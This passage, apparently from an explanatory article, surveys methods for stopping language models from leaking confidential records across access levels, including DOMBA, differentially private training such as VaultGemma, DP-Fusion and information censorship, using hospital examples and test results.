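2. It divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean over the whole vocabulary. The results, r₁(t) and r₂(t), show how likely a token is compared with a typical one.
3. For every token, it keeps the smaller of r₁(t) and r₂(t).
4. It rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1 and draws the next token.

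Suppose a user asks who will be the next head of surgery. The first model was trained on board minutes that name Dr Okafor, and it gives "Okafor" a probability of 60%. The second model gives it 0.01%. The first model's other probabilities are the same as the second's, but scaled down to fit into the remaining 40%. The second step undoes this scaling, so the two models' numbers match for every token except "Okafor". For that token, the second model's number is smaller, so the pair outputs "Okafor" about 0.01% of the time.

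*DOMBA* measures a leak by a token's "exposure", which is how many times larger its relative probability is in the pair than in one of the two models. For every token and either model,

exposure ≤ √m,

where m is the geometric mean, over the vocabulary, of the factor by which r₁ and r₂ differ. If that factor is typically 4, no token's exposure can exceed 2. No other way of combining the models could guarantee a lower limit, because any combination has at least one token whose exposure is √m or more.

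### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits how far the pair can raise a token's probability but not how far it can lower it. Suppose the hospital will close one of four wards, and the second model gives each ward 25%. The first model has learned that maternity will close and the others will stay open, so it gives maternity 97% and the others 1% each. Both models give all unrelated words the same probabilities. The smaller probabilities for each ward are in the ratio 25 : 1 : 1 : 1, so after rescaling the pair outputs "maternity" 89% of the time.

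The exposure of "maternity" is still only about 1 because the rescaling raised unrelated words by the same factor. The leak comes from the three wards the pair now avoids, just as a model can reveal a secret number by never writing it.

The bound also applies to each token separately, so an exposure of 2 at each of ten tokens multiplies to about 1,000 for the whole phrase.

Finally, the method assumes that no secret appears in both groups. Departments that share secrets have to be in the same group, so if a chain of shared secrets connects every department, no safe division exists. *DOMBA* suggests that most organisations can be divided safely because their documents cover diverse topics. A hospital probably can't, since a patient's epilepsy may be in the notes of her neurologist, cardiologist and pharmacist.

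### How well the pair works

The tests used 10,829 recipes, where each of ten kinds of dish was an access level, and 22,742 film reviews, where each of 50 films was a level. The secrets were unusual ingredients and actors' names. An attack tried to tell real secrets from decoys. Its score is the chance that it ranks a real secret above a decoy, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Perplexity was measured on text from the user's own level, and lower is better. SUBMIX is an earlier method that mixes several models under a form of differential privacy.

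| | One model for everything | Separate model per level | SUBMIX | DOMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes: perplexity | 15.6 | 27.9 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| Reviews: perplexity | 41.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| Recipes: attack score | 0.81 | not tested | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Reviews: attack score | 0.83 | not tested | 0.80 | 0.62 |

DOMBA predicted text almost as well as a single unprotected model, and far better than separate models, which had too little data. The attack still did better than guessing, particularly on the reviews. The base model had only 117 million weights. The researchers chose it because it was trained on books collected by 2015, so it could have learned little about the films.

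Running two models takes more computation than running one, and the tests did not cover users with several access levels. The *DOMBA* preprint also notes that taking the smaller of the two numbers gives an organisation no way to strengthen the protection. It suggests adding differential privacy, which has an adjustable limit.

### Noise during training

Differential privacy can apply to training as well as to published statistics. At each training step, the software computes how each example in a batch would change the model's weights, caps the size of each change, and adds the changes together with random noise. No single example can move the weights by more than the cap in that step, and the noise hides most of that movement.

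The guarantee covers the finished weights, so, as with published noisy counts, further questions don't weaken it.

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, entirely this way. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or a page or two of text. One sequence can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a failure allowance of roughly one in nine billion. Each training step averaged over about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise small relative to what the model learned.

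The protection greatly reduced VaultGemma's performance. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test, while Gemma 3, a model of the same size without this protection, answered 40%. Overall, VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. When Google's researchers gave it the openings of about a million training passages, it did not reproduce the continuation of any of them.

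### A secret in a thousand documents

Bhatt and colleagues object to using differential privacy for access control because standard guarantees protect individual records, but a department's plans may run through many related records, all of which a given user is forbidden to read. With an epsilon of 2 per document, a project described in 1,000 documents has a combined epsilon of 2,000, which provides no meaningful limit. To bring the total back to 2, the hospital would need an epsilon of 0.002 per document. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting such large groups would make the model perform too poorly to be usable.

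Sinha and McKenna (2025), announcing VaultGemma for Google, explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. When records belong to identifiable users, they recommend protecting all of each user's data together. VaultGemma's guarantee counts even exact copies separately, and its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

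Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested how often VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, reproduces repeated text. They gave it the first half of each of 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2, which has twice as many weights and was trained without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which doesn't cover repeated text. But an organisation's important secrets are likely to be repeated, because people have to work on them.

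The objection is decisive against protecting one record at a time, but a method can instead treat everything a department wrote as a single block, as DOMBA does. Whether psychiatry's secret is in 1,000 documents or 10,000, the second model was trained on none of them. However, if someone forwards one psychiatric memo to cardiology, the second model may learn the secret too, in which case the bound no longer protects it. Differential privacy in training works best for isolated documents like that memo, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

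### Blending answers with and without the secret

A block is easier to define when it is in the model's context than when it is scattered through the training data. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, let a model read a protected block and limit the block's influence on each token of the answer. Somebody first marks the protected text. The software then runs the model twice for every token, once with the marked text and once with blanks of the same length in its place. It blends the two sets of probabilities:

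blend = λ × (with the text) + (1 − λ) × (without it).

The software uses the largest λ, up to 1, that keeps the blend within a set distance of the version without the protected text. If there are several protected groups, it does this for each group and averages the blends.

Suppose the assistant is recommending transport for Mrs Lindqvist and the next word must be "taxi" or "bus". Without her diagnosis, the model says "taxi" 20% of the time, and with it, 90%. DP-Fusion measures the distance between the blend p and the version without the diagnosis, q, as

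ln Σ p(w)² / q(w),

and also applies the limit with p and q exchanged. At the strictest setting Thareja and colleagues tested, a limit of 0.01, the blend says "taxi" about 24% of the time. At the loosest, 0.10, it says so about 33% of the time. The diagnosis has some effect, but the receptionist will usually hear "bus", which is the wrong advice.

The main test had a small model paraphrase rulings of the European Court of Human Rights without revealing names, dates and other personal details. An attacker who knew the rest of the document had to choose the hidden details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts the original ruling.

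| | Full text | Details removed | DP-Fusion, strictest | DP-Fusion, loosest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.03 | 1.46 | 1.459 | 1.426 |
| Attacker chose correctly | 63% | 28% | 26% | 29% |

Even the loosest setting recovered only about 8% of what was lost by removing the details. Thareja and colleagues attribute the small gain to how little of each ruling was sensitive, and found a larger gain on medical texts with more protected material. The attacker also did better than chance when the details were missing, because the surrounding text contained hints. DP-Fusion can't prevent that, since its guarantee covers only text that someone has marked as sensitive.

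This design meets the objection about linked records, because the limit is the same whether the block contains one word or 1,000 documents. But the limit is weak. Epsilon for the whole paraphrase was between 16 and 66, and even an epsilon of 16 allows the protected data to change the probability of a given output by a factor of nearly nine million. The low success rate of the attacks in tests is reassuring, but the proof guarantees far less protection than those results suggest.

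### Three hundred small steps

Epsilon grows so large because an answer contains many tokens, each of which can reveal a little. Suppose every token has an epsilon of 0.1, so that the protected text can change its probability by about 10%. A reply of 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, then has a total of

300 × 0.1 = 30,

which allows a factor of about ten trillion.

Simple addition assumes that every token leaks as much as it can in the same direction. In reality some tokens will point towards epilepsy and others away from it. Thareja and colleagues use a more precise method, Rényi accounting, which takes this into account. For T tokens with an epsilon of ε each, it gives a total of

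T × α × ε²/2 + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

where δ is the probability that the limit may fail, and α can be any number above 1. With 300 tokens, a δ of one in a million and α = 4, the total is 6 + 4.6 = 10.6.

The tighter accounting therefore removes about two thirds of the epsilon without changing the system. But an epsilon of 10.6 still allows one reply to change the odds of a diagnosis by a factor of about 40,000. A receptionist who thought there was a 1% chance that Mrs Lindqvist had epilepsy could in principle become more than 99% sure after reading it. Keeping the total epsilon at 1 would limit each token to about 0.011, and the diagnosis could then raise the chance of "taxi" only from 20% to about 20.2%.

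Further replies draw on the same budget. Ten replies of 300 tokens, with an epsilon of 0.1 per token, come to about 44 by the tighter method. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated prompts reveal in a related setting, where a company disguises its prices and costs before sending them to an AI provider. With one method of disguise, the provider could estimate a product's profit margin to within five percentage points 25% of the time from a single prompt, and 59% of the time from 16 prompts about the same product, each disguised afresh. The provider can combine the differently disguised prompts, much as a user can repeat a count and average out the fresh noise.

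*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) aims to keep long outputs both private and useful. It trains 128 adapters, each on a different half of the private records, and adds more noise the more the adapters disagree. If they all predict the same next word, that word reveals little about any one record and needs little noise. The system kept 98% of the benefit of the private data over outputs of 100 to a million tokens. PMixED, an earlier method whose outputs become more like a public model's as the text gets longer, kept at most 56%.

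This guarantee limits how well an observer can tell whether a particular record was in the training data, but it doesn't stop the system from repeating what a record contains. The system still produced a memorised test phrase even when the observer gained no measurable advantage. The guarantee may be acceptable for hiding who took part in a study, but it is useless for keeping the phrase itself secret.

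Long inputs are a separate problem. *DP-MIND* (2026) notes that existing methods don't systematically handle contexts of a million tokens, which an organisation might need if it wanted a model to read a whole department's files.

### A limit on one forbidden question

All these methods start from protected text and limit its influence. An organisation could instead start from a question that a user must not be able to answer, and limit how much all the replies together reveal about it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* calls this information censorship. It is meant to counter an attack that resembles a tracker but uses harmless-looking questions instead of statistical queries.

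The measure compares an attacker's beliefs before and after a conversation h. If A is the set of forbidden answers, the leakage is

Σ p(a | h) × ln[p(a | h) / p(a)], summed over every a in A.

Suppose the only forbidden answer is that Mrs Lindqvist has epilepsy. If a receptionist's belief in that answer rises from 5% to 50%, the leakage is 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15. If it rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, also a tenfold increase, the leakage is a hundred times smaller. An attacker who becomes sure of a permitted answer adds nothing to the total, so the hospital would have to add "she does not have epilepsy" to the list of forbidden answers if that is also confidential.

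A censorship mechanism must keep the expected leakage below a limit for every series of k questions and every attacker in an assumed range of prior beliefs. The simplest one is randomised response. The software passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, where

t = limit / (largest expected leakage from any one answer),

or 1 if that is smaller. An empty reply reveals nothing, because the software decides at random, so the expected leakage falls in proportion to t.

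If the worst answer would leak 2 and the limit is 0.1, t is 5%. A user who asks the same question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting that answer at least once. To keep the total leak over 20 questions to 0.1, the software would have to lower t to 0.25%, or one reply in 400. The limit applies only on average, so a single reply may still reveal everything.

Honest users lose just as much, because wherever the mechanism applies, an assistant that answers 5% of the time is 5% as useful. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* also proves a more general limit that holds for any such mechanism: an answer can teach an honest user much only if it concerns something sufficiently different from the forbidden question. For example, a receptionist who asks whether Mrs Lindqvist needs a taxi can learn little, because that question is very close to the forbidden one.

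The idea is still valuable as a definition because it covers conclusions a user could draw from permitted facts, which noninterference does not. Using it would require knowing the worst question anyone could ask and the beliefs of everyone who might ask it. A hospital might be able to work these out for a short list of possible diagnoses, but it could hardly do so for an assistant that discusses any topic.

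### Style and trends, but not facts

Limiting each record's influence works for information that many records share. A model can learn the tone of a hospital's letters, its abbreviations and the usual order of a referral from thousands of examples, and removing any one example would barely change what it learns. The same is true of a trend in waiting times or a summary of 5,000 complaints. The method doesn't work for a summary of one confidential report, because everything in the summary comes from that report.

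A limit low enough to protect an exact fact, such as a four-digit door code, also prevents the model from giving that fact to anyone covered by the limit. If a model without access to the code would guess it once in 10,000 attempts, a model that gives it correctly 95% of the time is 9,500 times as likely to give it. That requires an epsilon of at least 9.2 for the answer, whatever the method.

Noise added during training affects authorised users too. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught GPT-2, a small older model, invented facts such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once in the data, after 15 passes through it. With noise at an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in the data. VaultGemma learned repeated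 text at an epsilon of 2, probably because it averaged over so many sequences that the noise mattered less. A hospital's own records are unlikely to approach that scale.

The privately trained models made errors as well as leaving out what they had failed to learn. When asked to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, VaultGemma got about 40% of its claims right, compared with about 50% for Gemma 3. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more words, including wrong ones. A doctor could use such a model to draft a referral in the hospital's usual style, but the software should copy the diagnosis and lithium dose from the patient's record, after checking that the doctor may read it.
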